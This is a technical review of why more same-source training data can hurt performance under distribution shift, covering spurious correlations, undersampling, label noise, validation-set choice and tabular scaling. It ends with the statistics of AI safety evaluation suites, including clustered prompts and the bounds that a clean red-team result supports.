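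To isolate statistical skew, the researchers built a training set in which each image appeared both with a cue that matched its label and with one that did not. They then added copies of the matching versions until they outnumbered the non-matching ones ten to one. The copies added no new points for the classifier to separate, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the enlarged set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue, on both handwritten digits and photographs, because the proportions of matching and non-matching images had changed. In the photograph task, the training set grew from 50,000 entries to 455,000, all derived from 5,000 distinct images.

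### Removing majority cases

If extra majority cases strengthen a cue, discarding some should weaken it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), using models large enough to fit every training case. Such a model can learn a rule that is only roughly right and memorise the exceptions. They hypothesised that training favours whichever rule leaves fewer exceptions to memorise.

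Suppose a cue is right for every majority case and wrong for every minority case, while the genuine feature is wrong for 10% of each group. With 50 cases in each group, the cue leaves 50 exceptions to memorise and the genuine feature leaves 10. With 450 majority cases and 50 minority cases, both leave 50. If only the majority group grows further, the cue leaves fewer exceptions than the genuine feature. As with geometric skew, enlarging both groups in proportion doesn't change which rule leaves fewer exceptions.

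Giving minority cases more weight is a common remedy, but it largely failed for the large models. For linear models that fit every case, reweighting makes no difference in the limit. On the CelebA hair-colour test, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest reweighted network and over 60% for large ones. The researchers then discarded cases at random until all four combinations of hair colour and sex had the same number of cases.

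| Training method on CelebA | Share of data used | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, large network | 100% | 4.6% | Over 50% |
| Reweighted, smallest network | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Majority cases discarded, large network | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Compared with standard training, discarding 96.6% of the photographs greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points. The network trained on all the photographs would make fewer mistakes overall on a population with CelebA's mixture, but the one trained on the small balanced set could easily be the better choice for a population with many more blond men.

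Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared discarding examples with reweighting them on CelebA and three other datasets: Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), MultiNLI (pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" suggest a contradiction) and CivilComments (online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims are associated with toxicity). The table shows worst-group accuracy.

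| Dataset | Standard training | Groups balanced by discarding | Groups balanced by reweighting | Classes balanced by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 79.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 64.9% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 51.2% |

Reweighting, which kept all the data, did about as well as discarding, so most of the gain seems to come from balance rather than from having fewer cases. This is consistent with reweighting's earlier failure, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method, including when to stop training, on validation data with known groups. In a toy example, the benefit of reweighting faded when training went on too long. Sagawa and colleagues also found that reweighting worked better when strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, kept the model from fitting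 every case. Discarding was less sensitive to these choices and much faster.

Balancing only the classes was a poor substitute. In CelebA, cutting the non-blond class to the size of the blond one discards most of the data and leaves 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 65% of the remaining women are blond, compared with 11% of the men, so sex is still a strong cue for hair colour.

Theorists then asked what the discarded cases had been worth. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves a limit for label shift that depends only on the number of minority cases, n_min. For any learning method, there is some population on which its expected error exceeds the best possible by at least

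1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

Halving this limit takes eight times as many minority cases, and adding majority cases does not reduce it. The limit is tiny (about 0.017 percentage points for 1,000 minority cases), so the result matters mainly for how fast error can fall. The result concerns the worst case, so majority cases may still help a great deal on a particular problem. The proof does not show that they do harm.

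*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2023) gives an explanation based on extreme values. A max-margin classifier on one feature places its boundary midway between the nearest cases of two groups. The larger group's most extreme cases usually lie further from its centre, which pushes the boundary towards the smaller group. For bell-shaped data with 10,000 cases in one group and 100 in the other, the boundary moves by about 0.67 standard deviations. If both groups grow a hundredfold, this shift falls to about 0.5. With heavy tails, where extreme values keep getting much larger as the sample grows, the shift can increase instead. This is one way that more data from the same source could do harm, at least while a boundary can still separate the groups.

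Later results for balancing without group labels were mixed. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested a method that draws training examples equally from each class. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9% on CelebA and from 53.3% to 58.1% on CivilComments, but lowered it slightly on Waterbirds. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, it lowered in-distribution accuracy from 51.1% to 39.3% without improving worst-group accuracy.

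Discarding majority cases is therefore most likely to help when a model would otherwise fit every case, the developer knows which groups matter, and reweighting with regularisation is impractical. The smallest group must also be large enough to learn from. Balancing Waterbirds this way leaves only 224 pictures, and the networks in both studies could learn from so few because they had been pretrained on ImageNet.

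### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Models with better in-distribution accuracy usually have better out-of-distribution accuracy too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how wrong labels can reverse this pattern, so that a larger sample raises in-distribution accuracy but lowers out-of-distribution accuracy.

Genuine features cannot explain a wrong label, so a model can fit one only by using "nuisance" features, which have no bearing on the true answer. If 20% of labels are wrong, a sample of 300 contains 60 errors to memorise and a sample of 3,000 contains 600. On new cases from the same source, the effects of the nuisance features partly cancel out. But they add up if the target population shifts many of these features in directions that all lower the score.

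The theorem concerns a linear classifier with non-zero weights on K nuisance features, and a shift that changes only nuisance features. It has three conditions:

- The sizes of those weights lie between τ and M.
- The average shift opposes the weights, with a weighted average strength of at least γ.
- The highest score of any case classified as positive, C, is no more than τγK.

Then, for each case classified as positive, the chance that the shift turns it negative is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

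Γ = K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²)

and σ measures the random spread of the shift in each feature. Suppose that all the nuisance weights are equal in size, the highest score is ten times that size, γ is 0.25 and σ is 1. The guaranteed chance of a flip is then about 6% with 50 nuisance features, 68% with 100 and 98% with 200. If a larger sample brings more nuisance features into use, it can therefore greatly increase the damage.

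Sanyal and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one genuine feature and 299 nuisance features. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to samples of different sizes. In-distribution accuracy rose with sample size whether or not the labels were noisy. Out-of-distribution accuracy also rose when all the labels were right, but when 20% were wrong, it fell at every penalty strength they tried.

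The shift in this simulation was unusually adversarial. After training each model, the researchers looked at its weights and moved the nuisance features in the opposite direction, so the model trained on each larger sample was tested on a new shift designed against it. When they varied the direction, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related if the shift was within 45° of the worst direction, but became more positively related as the angle approached 90°. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 3° from perpendicular to the worst one. A real shift would therefore need a systematic cause to come close to the worst direction, such as the reversal of many cues the model had learned.

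The fall in OOD accuracy also cannot continue forever in this simulation. The nuisance features carry no information about the label, so their weights must shrink towards zero once the cases far outnumber the 300 features. The harm would persist only if the model kept enough spare capacity to memorise the growing number of wrong labels.

Experiments on images support part of the account. On coloured handwritten digits, ID and OOD accuracy were positively related across networks when few labels were wrong and negatively related when many were. The researchers also trained about 400 networks on satellite images whose region predicted the label 90% of the time. With a label-noise rate of 50%, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively related among networks that fitted every training label. They were not negatively related among networks trained on clean labels, or among those that early stopping,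 regularisation or small size kept from fitting every label. But these experiments varied the models and the noise, not the number of training cases, so they don't show that a larger sample would make any given network worse.

Some of the conditions are common. Datasets collected automatically from the web contain wrong labels, and networks that make many passes over a modest dataset can often fit every label. But a noise rate of 50% is extreme, and a model that sees each example only a few times has less opportunity to memorise it. How closely the shift aligns with the learned weights is the hardest condition to judge, because it depends on a target population the developer may not have seen.

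### Classifiers that model the whole input

The choice of learner also affects whether a cue gains influence. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an input, P(y | x). Once a cue makes the majority cases easy, their loss is close to zero and they contribute little to further training. A generative classifier instead learns how inputs look for each label, P(x | y), then uses Bayes' rule to choose the most probable label. In animal photos, for example, it cannot reach a low loss by learning the background alone, because it has to account for the animal too.

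Li and colleagues built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they added noise to a picture and had a diffusion model remove it once for each possible label, then predicted the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they put a marker for each possible label at the start of the passage and chose the label that made the words most probable.

The next table compares these classifiers with standard discriminative training. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at an unseen hospital for Camelyon17 (microscope slides), and worst-region accuracy at a later date for FMoW.

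| Benchmark | Standard, ID | Generative, ID | Standard, shifted or worst group | Generative, shifted or worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

Generative classifiers did better under shift on all five benchmarks, but lost nearly 11 points of in-distribution accuracy on CivilComments. On CelebA, their advantage over simple class balancing was only half a point. Li and colleagues enlarged the discriminative networks to test whether the generative image models did better because they were larger, but this did not close the gap. On Waterbirds, part of the advantage depended on a pretrained component that compressed the images. Replacing it with a simpler method lowered worst-group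 accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%.

Standard networks in the study by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, higher than the generative classifiers. Those networks had been pretrained and tuned for the worst group, whereas Li and colleagues trained their main classifiers from scratch and tuned them only on in-distribution data. Li and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that the type of learner matters under equal conditions, but weaker evidence that developers should switch to generative classifiers. The computation required is another obstacle, since classifying one picture into two classes took 200 attempts at removing noise.

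In a simpler experiment, Li and colleagues trained two linear methods on one genuine feature, one cue that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, gave the cue almost no weight even with 16 training cases. Logistic regression, a discriminative method, relied heavily on the cue until it had thousands of cases and then relied on it less, so more data from the same skewed source reduced the harm. A likely reason is that logistic regression could use the noise features to memorise the exceptions to the cue only when it had few cases.

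When the researchers made the genuine feature less reliable by raising its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative method, linear discriminant analysis, lost its advantage and did worse than logistic regression on both ID and OOD cases. They conclude that generative classifiers favour features that predict the label consistently. This bias helps when the genuine feature is more consistent than the cue, but can hurt when it is less consistent.

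### Double descent

More data can also raise error when the sample is not skewed, as Nakkiran showed in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). This is called sample-wise double descent because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the sample grows. The peak occurs near the point where the model is only just flexible enough to fit every training case.

Suppose a linear regression has d independent features, each with a variance of 1, and the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1. The outcomes contain noise with variance σ². If several sets of coefficients fit the training cases perfectly, the method chooses the one with the smallest norm. Its expected squared error on new cases from the same distribution, excluding their own noise, is

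1 − n/d + σ²n/(d − n − 1) when n is less than d − 1

σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n is more than d + 1

The table uses 1,000 features and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The last column gives the approximate error with the best ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients.

| Training cases | Error without a penalty | Error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
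| 990 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Increasing the sample from 900 to 990 cases makes the unpenalised error almost six times as large. Near 1,000 cases, almost no choice remains in which coefficients fit every case, and those that do may have to be huge to reproduce the noise. The penalty keeps them from growing that large. In 2020, Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the best ridge penalty removes the rise in error entirely for this kind of regression.

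Double descent also raises error on new cases from the training distribution, so a developer can see it in an ordinary held-out test set. But when a model learns a misleading cue, accuracy on such a test set may keep improving.

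## Choosing models with validation data that share the skew

Developers use held-out data to choose models as well as to test them. They typically train many versions of a model, with different sizes, learning rates and penalties on large weights, and score each one on a validation set, a batch of labelled cases kept out of training. They also save copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best validation score, which is effectively a choice of when to stop training.

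If the validation cases come from the same skewed source as the training cases, the version that fits the skew best tends to score highest. Suppose version A is right on 90% of ID cases and 85% of target cases, while version B relies more on a spurious cue and is right on 91% of ID cases and 80% of target cases. Suppose also that only one of the two is right on 10% of ID cases. The table shows roughly how often a developer comparing them on an ID validation set would choose B.

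| ID validation cases | Chance of choosing B | Average target accuracy of the chosen version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 81.9% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 80.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

A developer who sets aside a fixed share of the dataset for validation would therefore make the wrong choice more often as the dataset grows, even though neither version has changed. Target cases are far more useful. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 15% of target cases, a validation set of 100 of them would favour A about 90% of the time.

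All this depends on the better ID model being the worse OOD model, and researchers have disagreed about how common that is.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a set of new images collected in nearly the same way. It accounted for 98.4% when models were tested on satellite images from later years and scored by their accuracy in the worst region.

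The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise when two classes form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. In their model, the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

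probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 82% of shifted cases right, and one with 99% gets about 95%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but the better ID classifier remains the better OOD one.

The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. Sanyal and colleagues deliberately broke that assumption by moving nuisance features against the learned weights, and the relation reversed.

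Miller and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, ranging from 1% to 80% of the full set. Networks trained on more data moved up the same line, and they found the same pattern on four other pairs of datasets, including the satellite images. For shifts like these, adding data from the same source improves OOD accuracy by a predictable amount, and a developer can safely choose models by ID score.

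The relation was weaker under other shifts. When the researchers added random noise to the test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variance, though this rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. The paper lists iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, among its precise trends, but the line accounted for 88% of the variance there for networks pretrained on ImageNet and only 54% for models trained from scratch.

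The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the set of microscope slides in which the test images come from an unseen hospital. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%, so choosing a model by ID score on this dataset is close to choosing at random. Some of the scatter may come from the test set, because images from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, leaving fewer independent cases than images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Miller and colleagues produced similar scatter by filling a test set with altered copies of a few images.

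### Trade-offs that selection can hide

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 to compare classifiers built on the same network. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences came mostly from how long the last layer had trained.

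These classifiers all had similar ID accuracies, so the researchers trained another 24,000 with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. The new classifiers had a much wider range of ID accuracies. As ID accuracy rose, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell.

Selecting which models to plot can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the points formed a vertical line because ID accuracy was nearly equal and OOD accuracy varied widely. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had found such a line and reported no trade-off. Studies that keep only the models with the best ID score cannot detect a trade-off either, because they discard any model with slightly lower ID accuracy and better OOD accuracy.

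Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers that changes over time, the checkpoints with the best ID accuracy were often poor choices for OOD accuracy. They also found the pattern in other researchers' published results. In one study, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the shifts were severe. They moved together on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

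This evidence shows that inverse relations occur on real data, but it gives little indication of how often, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. Their clearest graphs rely on classifiers that they deliberately made unlike one another. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of Camelyon17, because methods that use extra knowledge of the task have beaten all of their classifiers on both measures.

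The two papers compared different kinds of models, which helps reconcile their findings. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and a much better model is usually better both in and out of distribution. Teney and colleagues compared nearly finished versions of the same network, which is closer to what a developer does when choosing a checkpoint. They also argue that more data from the same source would probably not remove an inverse relation, because the source would still be biased, but they did not test this by changing the size of the training set.

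### Eight tables with up to ten million rows

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied training-set size on eight prediction tasks and compared in-distribution with out-of-distribution validation data. The tasks included forecasting weather, spotting bank fraud, judging how well a document answers a search query, and predicting whether a flight would leave more than 15 minutes late.

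In seven of the eight tasks, the shift came from time. The flight models, for example, trained on data from 2016 to 2022, with validation cases from 2023 and test cases from 2024. The eighth, the search task Istella, used separate groups of queries. The researchers also set aside random rows from the training data as ID validation and test sets. The training sets doubled in size from 10,000 to 5.12 million cases, each containing the one before, and seven tasks had a final set of about 9 million cases or more. The validation and test sets stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests same-source enlargement on real data with little else changing.

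The next table shows OOD test results when the researchers also used OOD validation data to choose settings. RMSE is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. Average precision (AP) measures how well a model ranks positive cases above the others, so higher is better. With random ranking, AP roughly equals the share of positives, about 0.005 for bank fraud.

| Task and measure | Neural network, 10,000 cases | Neural network, largest set | LightGBM, 10,000 cases | LightGBM, largest set |
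|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, RMSE | 1.665 | 1.443 | 1.621 | 1.413 |
| Istella, RMSE | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.168 | 0.129 |
| Maps Routing, RMSE | 0.168 | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.159 |
| Cooking Time, RMSE | 0.490 | 0.476 | 0.489 | 0.477 |
| Delivery ETA, RMSE | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| Jane Street (market data), RMSE | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| Flight Delay, AP | 0.346 | 0.373 | 0.344 | 0.370 |
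| Bank Fraud, AP | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.087 |

More data from the same source helped on every task, for both the neural network and LightGBM, the boosted-tree method. The network's error fell by 16% on Istella and 13% on Weather, but by less than 3% on Cooking Time and 0.3% on Jane Street. On most tasks, the network was still improving at the largest sizes. The main exceptions were Jane Street, where gains largely stopped by about a million cases, and Weather, where the network did no better with the full set than with 5.12 million cases.

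### Which model size the validation data favour

To see how validation data affect the choice of model, Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 small networks. For each task and training-set size, they tried 11 widths, from about ten thousand to ten million parameters, and for each width 100 combinations of learning rate and penalty on large weights. They saved a score every 1,000 steps for 100,000 steps. For each width, they therefore used the validation data to choose the best of about 10,000 checkpoints, so small differences in ID score could easily affect the choice.

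When the researchers selected and tested networks on ID data, larger networks did better on almost every task, and their advantage grew with the training set. Increasing size beyond a moderate level brought little or no consistent gain when they selected and tested on OOD data, and about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best result on most tasks. The networks selected with ID and OOD validation data therefore differed more as the training set grew.

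That does not yet show harm, since a network can be larger than necessary without doing worse on the target. To test for harm directly, Rubachev and colleagues tuned a neural network and LightGBM twice at each training-set size, once on ID and once on OOD validation data, using the same training cases and number of tuning trials both times.

The choice of validation data usually made little difference to OOD performance with small training sets, but it mattered more from around a million cases. On Weather, Flight Delay and Cooking Time, networks selected on ID data kept improving on ID test cases as the training set grew, while their OOD performance got worse. Selecting on OOD data generally kept OOD performance stable or improved it, though it sometimes lowered ID performance.

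The extra cases alone cannot explain the decline, because the same cases did not cause one under OOD selection. A plausible explanation is that large samples let a network learn cues that are too weak to find in small ones, and the versions that use these cues then score better in ID validation. Rubachev and colleagues note the resemblance to the work of Teney and Sanyal, but they did not test what caused the decline on these tasks. They also changed the validation data for tuning and for stopping together, so the experiment doesn't show which change did more harm.

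ID selection harmed LightGBM's OOD performance less than the networks'. LightGBM often had smaller OOD gains than it did with OOD selection, or a milder decline than the pronounced one seen in the networks. The researchers do not explain the difference. It could come from how boosted trees learn, or from the range of settings they allowed, which capped each tree at 256 leaves.

The paper plots the declines but gives no figures for them, so their practical importance is hard to judge. The gains under OOD selection give some sense of scale. If a network lost everything it had gained beyond 10,000 cases, its error would be less than 3% above its lowest level on Cooking Time and about 15% above it on Weather.

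### Models that read the training set as context

The appendices do include figures for another kind of reversal. Tabular foundation models, which include the TabPFN, TabICL and Kumo families, are pretrained on many tables, most of them artificial. A user supplies labelled rows as context along with the cases to predict, and the model predicts them without further training. These models need no validation set, and Rubachev and colleagues used none in their main tests of them. The table shows some of the OOD results.

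| Model and task | Measure | 10,000 rows | 80,000 rows | 320,000 rows | 640,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo large, Cooking Time | RMSE | 0.4850 | 0.4825 | 0.4839 | 0.4852 |
| TabICL v2, Jane Street | RMSE | 0.8104 | 0.8081 | 0.8099 | 0.8115 |
| Kumo medium, Flight Delay | AP | 0.3582 | 0.3632 | 0.3556 | 0.3513 |
| TabPFN v3.5, Cooking Time | RMSE | 0.4909 | 0.4866 | 0.4847 | 0.4842 |
| TabPFN v3.5, Flight Delay | AP | 0.3559 | 0.3612 | 0.3662 | 0.3659 |

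In the first three rows, OOD performance improved up to 80,000 rows and then fell back to its starting level or below. The changes are small, at most about 3%, but exceed the variation between repeated runs. The declines may not be due to the shift, because a model could also do worse if it handles very long contexts poorly, and the tables give no ID results to distinguish the two explanations. The pattern was also inconsistent, since the large version of Kumo did not decline on Flight Delay. Most combinations of model and task improved with more rows.

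TabPFN v3.5 was among the steadier models, and the researchers used it in a follow-up that deliberately made the training data more skewed on three tasks. For Weather, they kept only the latest 10% of the training rows, which came from late spring, and tested in July. For Flight Delay, they kept only flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and for Cooking Time, only the earliest quarter of the data. They then provided 5,000 to 40,000 validation cases from the later period, which more closely resembled the target data.

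TabPFN received these target-like cases in its context, along with the skewed training rows. When there were few skewed rows, the target-like cases greatly improved its predictions, and 40,000 of them helped more than 5,000. But as the researchers added more skewed rows, OOD performance began to decline on all three tasks, even though all the target-like cases were still in the context.

Dilution would explain this, because 40,000 target-like rows make up 80% of a context that also has 10,000 skewed rows, but only about 6% of one that has 640,000. Nothing in the context marks the target-like rows as more relevant, so this resembles simply pooling two sources. Giving those rows more weight might help, as it did when De Silva and colleagues weighted sources by origin, but Rubachev and colleagues did not try it.

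The comparison model, an ordinary neural network, used the target-like cases only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Its OOD performance was generally stable or improved as the skewed training set grew. It did about as well with 5,000 validation cases as with 40,000, which suggests that model selection needs far fewer target cases than training does. The study did not test fewer than 5,000.

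Rubachev and colleagues do not rank the two approaches, and the network's steadier curve does not mean it predicts better at any given size. Neither approach made full use of the validation cases, since the network never learned from them and TabPFN never used them for selection. A developer could choose the network's settings on some target-like cases and then retrain with those cases included. How best to divide scarce target cases between training and selection remains an open question.

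### How far the tabular results apply

Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often ID selection does harm, and the pronounced declines occurred on only three. Seven of the eight shifts were changes over time, so the results may not apply to data from a hospital with unusual patients or a survey with too many graduates.

The validation sets were also large, with between 34,000 and 600,000 labelled cases at every training-set size. The flight models trained on the fewest cases therefore had ten times as many cases for validation as for training. Rubachev and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for small training sets. A team with that many labelled cases from the target would normally train on most of them.

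When the data shift over time, a developer can hold back the most recent data for validation, as the researchers did. This requires no extra labelling, but it keeps the newest cases out of training, and the latest period may still differ from the future. A developer whose sample lacks certain hospitals or kinds of people has no such data to hold back and must collect labelled cases from the target.

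Even with good validation data, researchers can only choose among the versions that training produces. If every version of the CoinRun agent had learned to run to the right, a validation set with coins in random places would have revealed the failure but not produced a better agent. Likewise, tuning De Silva and colleagues' network only on target images did not fix it.

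## Whether larger safety evaluation suites share the problem

A safety evaluation suite is a set of test cases, usually text prompts, that developers run on a model to estimate how often it does something harmful. Adding test cases improves the estimate for cases like those already in the suite, but whether it also improves the estimate for deployment, the target distribution here, depends on where the added cases come from.

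### A narrow interval around the wrong rate

Suppose a model fails in 4% of deployment cases but in only 2% of cases like those in the suite. With 100 items, the developer can expect about two failures, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0 to 4.7%, which includes the 4% deployment rate. With 10,000 items, the developer can expect about 200 failures, and the interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, which excludes it. The estimate is two points too low both times, as Meng's identity would predict for items from an unchanged source, but the larger suite would lead a reader to rule out the true rate.

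The error can also grow as a suite gets larger. Suppose half of the deployment cases are one-line requests, on which the model fails 1% of the time, and half are long conversations, on which it fails 7% of the time. The overall failure rate is again 4%, but a suite with 500 one-line requests and 100 long conversations gives an estimate of about 2%. One-line requests are the easiest items to produce, so a developer who wants a suite ten times as large may add only those, which would lower the estimate to about 1.1%.

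| Suite | One-line requests | Long conversations | Expected failure rate | Error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 100 | 2.0% | 2.0 points too low | ±1.1 points |
| Ten times as large, same mixture | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.0 points too low | ±0.35 points |
| Ten times as large, only one-line requests added | 5,900 | 100 | 1.1% | 2.9 points too low | ±0.26 points |

If the developer knows that half of all use consists of long conversations, they can correct the skew by calculating the two failure rates separately and weighting them equally. All three suites then give 4% on average. The margin is about 2.5 points for both the original suite and the last one. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 long conversations, so the 5,400 extra one-line requests barely reduce it. In the second suite, which has 1,000 long conversations, the margin falls to 0.8 points.

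### Many items from few templates

Suite items often come in families. A program may fill in the blanks of a template, or a language model may paraphrase a seed prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Let n be the number of items, m the number per template, and ρ the correlation between the model's results on two items from the same template. Each item is then correlated with m − 1 others, which makes the variance of the suite's average 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. The effective sample size for clustering, meaning the number of independent items that would carry as much information, is therefore

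n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to a suite with 40 templates.

| Items | Items per template | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective size if ρ = 0.5 | Effective size if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 211 | 73 | 44 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 367 | 79 | 44 |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 396 | 80 | 44 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 80 when ρ is 0.5. If the model fails on 2% of items, an analyst who treats 40,000 items as independent will report a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points. An effective size of 80 gives a margin of about 3.1 points.

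Correcting for clustering widens the interval but does not change the estimate. If each of the 40,000 items had its own template and all were one-line requests, the effective sample size would be 40,000, but the estimate would still be wrong for long conversations.

Benchmarks outside safety show how widely ρ can vary. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance using questions generated from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The average ρ across 30 models was 0.896, so the benchmark is only as informative as about 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 points to 7.5, so the benchmark cannot separate three leading models whose scores were within a point of each other. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258. Its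 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones, and unlimited answers to the same prompts would be equivalent to only about 465. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that prompts in widely used language-model benchmarks are not independent.

Several safety suites grew from a fixed set of seed prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports that the main part of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, started as 50 handwritten prompts, and a language model then generated ten more from each. With 520 items in about 50 families, the effective size would be about 270 if ρ were 0.1 and about 90 if it were 0.5. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45% of AdvBench's items are near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95.

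OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, began with 20 seed prompts per category. *aiXamine* (2025) reports that one language model wrote all the seeds and then rewrote each into five test prompts, and three other models voted on which rewrites to keep. Running the same process for longer would produce more rewrites but probably wouldn't add subjects missing from the seeds.

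Pooling suites adds new families of prompts, though perhaps fewer than the item count suggests. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combined prompts from seven public sources and removed near-duplicates, because repeated prompts and lightly modified attacks could give some sources too much weight. About 43,000 prompts remained. The filter compared wording, so it could miss prompts that make the same request in different words.

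Clustering also limits the value of repeated grading. Developers often use a language model to judge answers, and a model that misjudges an answer once is likely to misjudge it again. For the judge with the most correlated repeat ratings in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), going from 10 to 20 ratings of each item raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. Adding different judges is more useful than repeating the same one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. It estimates that using fewer items and more judges would reduce the standard error by 9% on the same budget.

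Users of a suite with very few sources may be unable to measure the uncertainty. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections for clustering give standard errors that are too small when a benchmark has only 2 to 10 sources. If each category of items comes from a single source, no analysis of those items can show how much results vary from source to source.

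### What a clean result establishes

Developers often want to report that a model passed a suite without a single failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, works out what such a result is worth. If a model fails on a share p of items, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of

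1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model has no failures on AdvBench's 520 items, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. With no failures on the largest of the eight suites she reviews, which has 2,100 items, the bound is 0.14%.

A suite of 520 items is quite informative about common failures. A model with a 1% failure rate would have only a 0.5% chance of passing every item. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance would be 59%, and reducing it to 5% would take 2,995 items. At 0.01%, it would take 29,956. A larger suite is therefore better for cases like those already in the suite, and current suites are far too small to detect rare harms.

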